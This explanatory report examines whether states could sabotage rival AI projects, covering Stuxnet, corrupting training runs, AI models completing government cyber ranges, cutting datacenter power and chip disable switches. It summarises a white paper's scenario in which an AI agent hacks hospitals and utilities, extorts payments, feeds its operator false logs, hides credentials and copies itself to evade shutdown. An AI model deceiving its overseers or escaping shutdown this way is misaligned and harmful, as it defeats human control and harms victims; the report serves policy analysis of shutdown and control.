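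*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay 2013) argues that turning a software flaw into a working weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defense more feasible, than most people assume. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton 2017) estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But it also finds that each side probably valued the stakes at about a hundred times what it spent, so the expense is unlikely to have influenced either much. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide their rivalry would presumably care even less about the expense.

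Lindsay adds that cyberattacks mainly give stronger states a little more power over weaker ones. Iran in 2009 was much weaker than the states that probably attacked it. The United States and China are closer to equals, and each could retaliate by sabotaging the other.

### Delay and denial

Deterrence by denial requires at least a high chance that sabotage will stop a project from reaching its goal, or delay it until the goal no longer brings the benefit the state wanted. A government that expects only a shorter delay can add the lost months to its schedule and carry on.

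Whether a delay is long enough to defeat a state's AI project depends on the state's goal. If the goal is to dominate rivals by being the only state with superintelligence, the project fails once a rival catches up, so a delay longer than the state's lead is as effective as stopping the project permanently. Dan Wang's estimate that American developers lead by six to nine months implies that China could prevent an American monopoly by delaying the leading American projects by nine months. This works only if China keeps its own pace, because the lead would be unchanged if the United States retaliated and set China back nine months too.

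Catching up does not help a government that mainly fears its rival will lose control of its AI. A dangerous system would be about as dangerous if it were finished nine months later, unless someone used the time to make it safer. Such a government would need to stop the project or keep delaying it.

Repeated sabotage can stop a project instead of only delaying it, but only if it destroys progress as fast as the victim makes it. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work and a saboteur strikes every three months. If each attack wipes out one month of progress, the project finishes after 17 months. If each wipes out two months, it finishes after 30. If each wipes out three months, it never finishes, because every attack erases all the progress made since the previous one. A saboteur would find that rate hard to sustain, since every attack gives the victim a chance to find the way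 in and close it.

Stuxnet fell far short of that rate, because Iran was producing enriched uranium faster after the centrifuges broke than before. Iran's program was still a target more than a decade later. In April 2021 a blackout hit Natanz, and Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that Albright suspected the sudden loss of power had wrecked some of the centrifuges.

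### Centrifuges and training runs compared

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as the precedent for quietly sabotaging AI training. They envisage hackers or insiders interfering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They base their claim that mutual deterrence already exists on the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's project. They class preparing cyberattacks on datacenters as a well-defined technical problem, but they class deciding when to use those attacks, and making this clear to a rival, as a "wicked" problem with no clean solution.

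MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival, and notes that even Stuxnet probably reached only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Judging whether MIRI is right requires comparing a training run with an enrichment plant.

Corrupting a model destroys less than breaking a centrifuge. Iran had to build a new centrifuge for each one that broke, but a developer whose model is corrupted can go back to a saved copy. The developer loses only the work done since that copy was saved and the time it takes to find the fault.

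Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and the developer saves a copy of the model every day. If interference begins on day 20 and the developer discovers it on day 22, the developer loses about three days of work. If nobody notices until day 60, every copy since day 20 may be damaged and the developer loses about 40 days. The saboteur therefore gains far more from staying hidden than from doing dramatic damage. But even losing a whole run would not ruin the developer's AI program, since final runs use only a minority of the developer's research compute.

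MIRI argues that developers track performance so closely during pre-training that they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers could notice a problem without recognizing it as an attack. Training has random elements, and its results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a disappointing model could look like bad luck. Stuxnet had similar cover because IR-1 centrifuges often failed anyway.

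Both points are right, and together they limit what hidden sabotage can do. A saboteur who wants the damage to pass for bad luck can do no more harm than ordinary bad luck does. Developers already deal with disappointing models by changing something and training another. Severe damage would set them back further, but they would start looking for a cause. The early version of Stuxnet may reflect the same compromise between damage and concealment, since it attacked only a third of the cascades in one section.

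Stuxnet also worked only on certain controllers connected to certain makes of motor equipment, and it checked that it had found enough of this equipment before it acted. One large section of Natanz showed no obvious widespread damage, and Albright and colleagues suggest that it may have used equipment from other suppliers. Iran had bought such parts from several countries, partly because sanctions and smuggling forced it to keep changing suppliers, and the resulting variety may have accidentally protected that section.

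MIRI expects a country's AI hardware to be varied as well, and to belong to different organizations, so defenders could detect an attack and stop it, by cutting the power if necessary, before it reached most of the machines. This protects a country better than it protects any one project. A large training run usually uses thousands of identical chips at one site, all running the same software, and is quite similar to Natanz in that respect. But an attack designed for one company's systems might not work on a competitor's. If China ruined OpenAI's training run, Anthropic and Google would still be training their own models, and China would have to attack them separately. A government that merged its companies' efforts into one national project would lose this protection.

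Timing favors the defender. The attackers at Natanz had years to study equipment that changed slowly, and they reportedly had copies to practice on. Frontier training runs last months, and the chips and software change from one generation to the next. A saboteur would need access before a run began, and the next run might use different machines. Practicing is easier in one respect, because a state can buy many of the same chips as its rival and test an attack on a small number of them. But reproducing a whole site would cost tens of billions of dollars, and an attack that worked on a few hundred chips might behave differently on a hundred thousand.

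The timing problem would be worst during an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks has said that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI replies that it might move too quickly for anyone to detect and respond to. Losing a week would set the project back further when progress was that fast, which would help a saboteur who already had access to its systems, but one who still had to gain access might have no time to act.

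Stuxnet and the comparison give more support to MIRI on whether sabotage has a lasting effect. Hendrycks and colleagues may well be right that a capable intelligence service could spoil a particular training run, but their argument requires that it could keep spoiling a whole country's runs, even after the victim knows what is happening. Stuxnet is not an example of that. Their proposal also allows for escalation from hidden sabotage to open attacks on datacenters, which would be more likely to stop the rival's training but would also raise the risk of war.

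### What AI has changed about hacking

Most of this evidence comes from a time when skilled people did all the work of an attack. AI systems can now do much of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and checks whether a model can take them over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. On December 1 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

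The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended security practices. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for the models to find. The table gives the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

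| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

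The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing safeguards matter much less for judging what a state could do than what a criminal could do with the public version, since a government might well have a model without them. The missing defenders matter more, because at the median pace a security team would have had 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and shut it out.

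In another test, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "elite," according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Models have also made progress on industrial equipment of the general kind that Stuxnet attacked. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

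For now, AI seems to help attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Over the summer, models from four leading American companies had reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said that none exploited new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Neglecting ordinary security is therefore more dangerous for an AI developer than before, but careful security can still prevent many attacks.

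AI also shortens the time a saboteur can keep secret access. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that AI allows people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever." Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. If a state found a flaw in its rival's systems and saved it for a crisis, the flaw might be fixed before then. The state would have to keep looking for new ones, although AI makes that easier too.

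To sabotage a training run, an attacker must break into the company's network, reach the systems that control the training, and do damage that the developer cannot quickly undo. The AI Security Institute's test measured how well models take over a network with nobody defending it, but not whether they could stay hidden from a developer's engineers for weeks or how fast the developer would recover.

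In the previous section's worked example, with a prize of 5 and an 80% chance of detecting a race, a shutdown attempt had to succeed more than about 42% of the time for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose sabotage requires getting in, staying hidden long enough and doing lasting damage, and that the last two steps each work half the time once the saboteur is in. Even if AI made getting in certain, sabotage would succeed only 25% of the time, and racing would still be the better choice. For restraint to be better, the last two steps would each have to work about 65% of the time.

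## Cutting the power to a datacenter

A state could try to stop a rival's training run by cutting off the datacenter's electricity. Unlike breaking into the developer's network, this requires no knowledge of the developer's software and no long wait inside its systems. But a large datacenter can keep running for some time after the grid fails, and most of the people who would lose power in an attack on the grid have nothing to do with AI.

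### How a large site gets its electricity

High-voltage lines bring grid power to a substation at or near the site, where transformers lower the voltage. The grid can carry the datacenter's whole load for as long as it works. The datacenter also has an uninterruptible power supply, which consists of batteries and electronics that constantly measure the incoming voltage. If the voltage sags, a switch moves the load to the batteries within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, and a signal starts the generators. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs these systems at Amazon Web Services, describes the sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). The batteries usually last minutes at full load, but diesel generators normally start in less than one minute.

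Operators commonly store enough diesel to run a site's generators for a day or two and arrange deliveries for longer outages. Gas turbines draw on a pipeline, so they can power a site for months, either as its main supply or as a backup. But few sites store much gas, so the turbines stop soon after the gas stops flowing.

Operators don't necessarily have backup power for everything. An outage is less of a problem for a training run than for a chatbot's customers, so a company might reasonably buy fewer generators for a site that only trains models.

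Diesel works much better for a medium-sized site than for the largest ones. A gallon releases about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a big generator turns a little under 40% of that into electricity, or roughly 15 kilowatt-hours. A 100-megawatt site uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so it would burn about 160,000 gallons daily, enough to fill 20 tanker trucks of 8,000 gallons each.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power, which counts the computing equipment but not the cooling. Running that equipment on diesel would take about 1.5 million gallons a day, or one tanker truck every eight minutes. In a regional blackout, the site would compete for fuel with hospitals, water utilities and phone companies. A site of this size could probably run for a day on diesel if it had enough generators and tanks, but running for a week would be very hard.

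Grids often recover before a datacenter's backup generators would run out of diesel. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, Spain restored its whole system within 24 hours and Portugal within about 12, according to the R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays*. After the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, most of the affected area had power again within 30 hours. Operators have to restart a grid in steps, beginning with the few power plants that can start without outside electricity. Recovery would take much longer if an attack destroyed large transformers, because replacements can take a year or more to arrive.

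### What an outage costs a training run

Suppose an attacker cuts all power to a site for three days during a 90-day training run. If the developer saves a copy of the model every hour, it loses three days and at most an hour of work, or about 3% of the schedule. Restarting thousands of machines also takes time, and some will fail when the power returns. If that adds another day, the total loss is still only about 4.4%.

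A power cut delays a project by roughly the length of the outage, unlike hidden corruption of the training software, which sets a project back further the longer it goes unnoticed. To erase a six-month lead by cutting power, a state would have to keep its rival's main training sites without power for about six months while its own project continued. One three-day outage a month would slow the rival by only a tenth.

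### Whether Washington could pull its own plug

According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an American datacenter quickly if an AI system escaped its operator's control. This would seem to be the easiest case, since the datacenter is in the government's own country.

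The paper considers a moderate emergency rather than an obvious threat to civilization, in which officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles. In its example, a mid-sized company adapts an AI agent for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer of the underlying model has licensed it out and cannot switch it off.

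Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end.

| Rung | Action | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or the company running the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts and credentials that no human knows about |
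| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Datacenter operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force the facility off the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is enough to fail, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
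| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The sixth rung matters only if the others fail. They could fail because the developer won't or can't act, because the AI has taken over the systems meant to control it, or because people can't agree in time that control is lost. These failures may well occur together, since a capable AI could cause them all by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

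The white paper identifies five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the machines running the AI, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which laws apply and which institutions should act. If a company refuses to shut down voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, and that disconnection from the grid is "at best a weak backstop." Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that the AI might copy itself elsewhere while a court was deciding. The white paper also finds that current policy proposals mostly address who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision.

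Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which datacenters kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of datacenters, has had several such events. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line there out of service. Datacenters across the area reacted to the disturbance by switching to their own generators, which removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid, according to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. About 1,500 megawatts had switched to backup power in July 2024, and about the same amount in February 2025.

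In the 2024 case, 60 datacenters switched to backup power at once, Quartz (2026) reported. Their own protective equipment disconnected them from the grid, not the utility. Most of the load stayed off the grid for hours, typically because sites with such equipment have to be reconnected by hand. Savalia writes in Power Magazine that such a transfer is a clean success from inside the building, because the computers never stop. After a substation fire in Loudoun County in 2025, the datacenters that depended on the substation used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environmental regulator.

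American authorities have some power to push datacenters off the grid, but they use it to prevent blackouts. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Energy Department had issued six emergency authorizations of this kind for PJM since May, and another for the operator of a grid that stretches from Montana to Louisiana. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that again let a power company direct large customers to their backup supplies. According to The Spokesman-Review, Texas passed a law in 2025 on cutting power to datacenters in grid emergencies, and its utility commission then had to decide when and how to do it. The federal orders tell datacenters to use their own generators, which relieves the grid but leaves the AI running.

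### What changes for a foreign state

Colgan and colleagues study only American domestic authority and the sites where companies run finished models for users. Several of their findings look different from the Chinese government's point of view.

A foreign saboteur would not be bound by American electricity law, but a foreign state also could not petition a court or order a utility to act. It could use the first five rungs only by hacking or coercing the companies involved. It could find large training sites more easily than the many smaller sites that can serve a finished model. Backup power would hinder a foreign government as much as a domestic one.

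The legal finding matters more if the two countries try to negotiate a shutdown agreement. The US government could not credibly promise to cut a datacenter's power within hours unless Congress first authorized it, and the promise would also have to cover the site's generators. The Chinese government presumably faces fewer legal obstacles because it owns the country's main grid companies. An agreement that relied on each government to switch off its own sites might therefore bind China's companies sooner than America's, although the United States would find it harder to check whether China had complied.

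### Precedents for reaching a rival's grid

Hackers have cut off electricity in another country at least twice, both times in Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, they attacked three regional distribution companies and left about 225,000 customers without power, according to a joint analysis by SANS, a security training organization, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*, the hackers had stolen operators' credentials, and they flooded the companies' phone lines so that customers could not report the outage. Some areas lost power for up to six hours. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia.

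A second attack, in December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off roughly a fifth of the city's electricity for about an hour. Teaching notes from LMU (2026) treat the two attacks as the first proof that hackers could cause widespread outages, and attribute the earlier attack to Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group.

Neither outage would have stopped a datacenter with working generators. An ordinary diesel reserve lasts well over six hours, and Ukrainian crews restored power largely by operating equipment by hand. The attacks show that a state can remotely disrupt a foreign grid, but the outages were much too short to be useful against an AI project.

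China may be preparing for a larger operation. A Chinese state hacking group that Western governments and companies call Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure networks. It uses tools already present in a network, a technique called "living off the land," so that its activity resembles an administrator's normal work. The Washington Times (2026) reports that investigators found Chinese hackers mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water networks, in the continental United States and on Guam.

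CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its partners concluded that the group behind the intrusions wants to be in position for disruptive or destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States." The TSA (2024), the transportation security agency, said in an accompanying announcement that such attacks would endanger Americans' physical safety and impede military readiness, and that Chinese activity has shifted from espionage toward preparing for disruption. China denies responsibility.

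A war over Taiwan fits that description better than a race for AI, but the same access could serve either purpose, and an American president considering a large AI project would have to take it into account. It is uncertain how much damage the access would allow. The 2024 warnings concern IT networks, which are a utility's ordinary computers, and hackers there still have to reach the separate equipment that controls the flow of electricity. In 2026 the American government went further and warned that China could use its access points to disrupt that equipment too. The United States does not disclose what access it has to China's grid.

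### Who else would lose power

The main objection to cutting the power is that homes and hospitals also depend on it. Even on Epoch AI's high estimate for late 2027, AI datacenters will use only about 5% of American electricity, so a nationwide blackout would deprive everyone else of about 19 units of electricity for every unit it took from AI.

The datacenters would also be among the last to stop working, because they have batteries, generators and staff to run them. Hospitals have generators too, but most homes do not, including those of people who depend on electric medical equipment or heating. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump 2022) recounts how, in the Texas winter storm of February 2021, power plants could not meet demand and operators had to disconnect customers. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. An attacker who cut the power in winter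 and waited for a datacenter to run out of diesel would have to accept casualties like these before the chips stopped running.

Short outages are much less harmful. *Electricity* (Apt, Morgan and Lave 2006), a study of how to protect essential services, starts from the observation that some blackouts are inevitable and that society has learned to cope with local and regional ones. But a datacenter can also get through any outage that society can easily cope with. Any blackout long enough to set back a training run would seriously harm the public first.

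Threatening a broad grid attack is therefore mostly deterrence by punishment. It might still work, because a government that doesn't fear losing a few days of training may well fear a week without power in its largest cities. But the deterrent would be the harm to the public, and a state could make the same threat in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. The threat would also be hard to believe, since carrying it out could start a war, possibly a nuclear one.

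In the earlier worked example with the smaller prize, restraint required a one-in-three chance that the rival would stop a race. Considered only as denial, the threat to cut power falls just short of that. If the rival detects 80% of races but backup power reduces the success of a shutdown to 40%, the chance is 32%. Racing is then slightly the better choice even if the rival is certain to act, and a rival that hesitates to black out cities is far from certain to act.

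A narrower attack would avoid much of this harm. Many large sites have their own substation, and disabling it would leave most of the neighbors with power, though they might still feel the effects. When the Virginia datacenters disconnected from the grid in July 2026, voltage and frequency jumped because power plants were suddenly producing too much, and the first wave of disconnections caused a second. Operators brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The Loudoun County fire is the closest thing to a test of such an attack, and the datacenters there ran on backup power for days. So an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes weeks to replace and then wait for the backup fuel to run out, or attack the generators too.

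Stopping the AI could itself do harm outside the AI industry. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) stress that datacenters and utilities depend on each other, because datacenters need power and water while utilities increasingly use AI to run their systems. As that use grows, even a perfectly targeted shutdown could disrupt the grid if it took down models that utilities rely on.

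### When datacenters make their own power

AI companies are building generation on site, mainly because a large grid connection can take years to obtain. xAI brought in gas turbines to get Colossus, its first big datacenter in Memphis, running quickly. Elon Musk has said that Colossus and two nearby sites will need nearly two gigawatts, according to a magazine report in the AI Incident Database. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make on-site generation easier by exempting power suppliers from federal regulation if they stay off the main grid, Reason (2026) reported.

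A contract with a power plant does not make a datacenter independent of the grid. A reactor at Three Mile Island is due to restart and provide 835 megawatts for Microsoft's datacenters, but its electricity will travel over the shared grid, so the contract will not keep the chips running if the grid fails.

Backup generators may also become part of the normal supply. Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026) warn in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use* that this would bring more noise and pollution to nearby residents. They work for Inlyte Energy, which develops batteries that compete with diesel. Regular use would make sabotage harder, because an operator that often runs its generators learns which ones don't start and stays in regular contact with its fuel suppliers.

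Some doubt that the trend toward off-grid datacenters will last. A Heatmap News article argues against separating datacenters from the rest of the electricity market, noting that AI chips last one to three years and power plants 25 to 30. If owners later connect their plants to the grid to sell spare power, the datacenters would have two power supplies, and an attacker would have to cut both.

An attack on the grid would barely affect a datacenter that runs on its own gas turbines, so whatever access Volt Typhoon has to American utilities would be of little use against it. But the turbines still depend on a pipeline, and a regional disaster could cut off their fuel. In the Texas storm, freezing weather disrupted gas supplies as well as power plants. Cutting a major pipeline would again hurt many other users, since homes and ordinary power plants burn the same gas.

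On-site generation also weakens the objection about hospitals, because a state could destroy a private power plant that serves only a datacenter without cutting power to anyone else. Manufacturers have long waiting lists for large turbines, so the site might be without its main supply for many months, which is long enough to matter in a race measured in months. But unless the attacking state could hack the turbines' controls, it would probably need missiles or saboteurs, and it could hardly pass off the destruction of a power plant as an ordinary blackout.

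## Disable switches built into chips and services

A state that attacks a datacenter's software or power supply has to find a way in, and its rival may repair the damage quickly. A switch inside the chips would need no break-in, because the chips would run only while someone outside kept giving permission. Researchers have designed several such switches, but no leading AI chip is known to contain one. Governments and suppliers already have cruder kinds of control over AI services, chips and chipmaking machines, and American or allied governments and companies hold most of the known examples.

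### How a licensed chip works

One of the main proposals is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It recommends putting a security module on every high-performance datacenter AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware, the low-level software that operates it, was out of date, or if it lacked a current operating license where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, much as a software company renews a product key.

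Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the license check in detail:

1. A security circuit on the chip generates a long random number and sends it to the authorizer, the body that grants permission, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number with a secret digital key. The signed number is the license.
3. The circuit checks the signature with a matching public key, which is part of its wiring. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot create one, so an owner who took the chip apart would find no secret that could forge a license.
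4. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to a stored usage allowance, which then falls by one with each operation.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work until a new license arrives.

An owner cannot reuse an old license, because the circuit generates a new random number each time.

A single circuit would be easy to target, so Petrie proposes thousands on each chip, each handling a small but necessary task such as routing data. The owner would have to defeat most of the circuits on every chip without damaging the logic around them, whereas in most computer security the attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie estimates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would occupy roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls that budget tight once each circuit includes proper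 defenses against tampering.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip without revealing the owner's secrets, or enforce a rule such as a limit on the size of a training run. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could therefore block a prohibited run and let other work continue, while refusing a plain license stops everything on the chip.

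Such rules are difficult to write. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the danger often comes from what people do with a result, which a chip cannot detect. They also consider ordinary operating licenses, which leave the judgment to a government.

### How long a refused chip keeps running

If each license is valid for 30 days and the chips get a new one every 10 days, a refusal takes between 20 and 30 days to stop the chips. They can run for another 30 days if the authorizer decides to refuse just after a renewal, but only 20 if it decides just before the next one.

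That is slow compared with a training run. To be sure of stopping a 90-day run, the authorizer would have to decide by day 60, and a decision after day 70 would come too late. The owner would learn of the refusal at the first missed renewal, with 20 days left. It could use that time to negotiate, copy the model's weights to another site or try to break the switch.

With shorter licenses, a refusal to renew would take effect sooner. If licenses lasted seven days and the chips renewed them daily, a refusal would take effect in six or seven days. But an honest owner whose connection failed might also have only six days to fix it. Petrie suggests licenses that last for a period of days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

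A license can also cover an amount of work instead of a period of time. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives a sample license for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last a typical AI chip about a week. When such a license runs out, the chip could either shut down or continue at reduced capacity, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). An owner refused a new license could stretch out the existing one by running a quarter of its chips at a time, which would keep a smaller project going for four times as long.

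In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance also starts at zero whenever a chip powers on. If a power cut got past a site's batteries and generators for even a few minutes, and the authorizer then refused new licenses, the chips would not start again and the owner would lose the remaining 20 to 30 days of allowance. Without that refusal, such a short cut would normally do little harm to a training run.

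### When the chip loses contact

Petrie's chips stop if they receive no signal from the authorizer. The alternative is a chip that runs until it receives an order to stop. With that design, a broken cable or a fire at the licensing office would not halt anyone's work, but an owner who expected a stop order could disconnect the chips from outside networks. The design therefore suits a cloud company that controls the machines it rents out, but is nearly useless against a state that has the chips in its own buildings.

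Chips that stop by default make the authorizer a critical point of failure. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licenses and defeat the switch.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the chips would always permit a baseline of computing. Small clusters could run anything, and larger ones could run work that particular authorities had already approved, such as serving a model known to be safe. A hospital or utility could then keep using its model while frontier training stopped. But the approval would be irrevocable, so the switch could not stop an approved model that later proved dangerous.

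### What engineers have built

Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the security features that a license system needs, according to CNAS. CNAS (2024) later noted that Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. Fist (2024) reports that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated that an Intel processor's security module could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. The demonstration controlled access to the model but did not disable an AI chip.

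In 2024 CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Petrie thought in 2024 that a weaker version in firmware could reach new and existing chips within a year in the best case. He published a more secure design in 2025, which has not been made into a working chip.

The hardest requirement for a disable switch is resisting an owner who can work on the chip in a laboratory. CNAS warns that commercial security features usually assume a weaker attacker. Petrie designed his switch mainly against a private group that might spend $1 billion secretly unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He treats a state openly attacking its own chips as a more ambitious case, but it would be the normal case between the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose periodic authorization for chips, but they present it as a way to reduce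 the number of working smuggled chips and concede that its security would be imperfect.

Inspections could make up for some of this weakness. CNAS suggests starting with tamper-evident chips, which would show permanent signs of interference but might not withstand it. These chips would be adequate where inspectors could visit occasionally. A state might accept such visits under an agreement but is unlikely to allow them without one.

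### Control that governments and suppliers already have

A government with authority over an AI company can stop the company's service without special hardware. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Export controls thus gave Washington a quick way to stop a service, although Colgan and colleagues found that it has no quick lawful way to cut a datacenter's power. But the order depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and Beijing could not have issued it.

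In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This would keep China from using them to make new chips, but chips already in datacenters would continue to work. It would not affect factories in China either, because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there.

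China has older ASML machines, which need servicing. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Refusing permission would be a much slower form of shutdown, because the machines would presumably deteriorate gradually.

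China has already objected to the possibility of a remote off-switch in AI chips. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export rules. The regulator cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such mechanism. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that chips should never have one, because hackers and hostile states could exploit it. He distinguished such controls from optional software that the owner operates, like a phone's remote-wipe feature. His objection would apply to an agreed off-switch even if everyone knew about it, because the owner would not control it.

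The Chip Security Act, which American lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this."

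Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signaled his support for the chip bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the bill.

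Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that buy its GPUs and rent them out, to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, according to Dylan Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that the software can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, and that Nvidia gave no starting date. A location check could become part of a disable switch, though it does not stop a chip by itself. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would lock unless they could confirm that they were close enough to an approved server.

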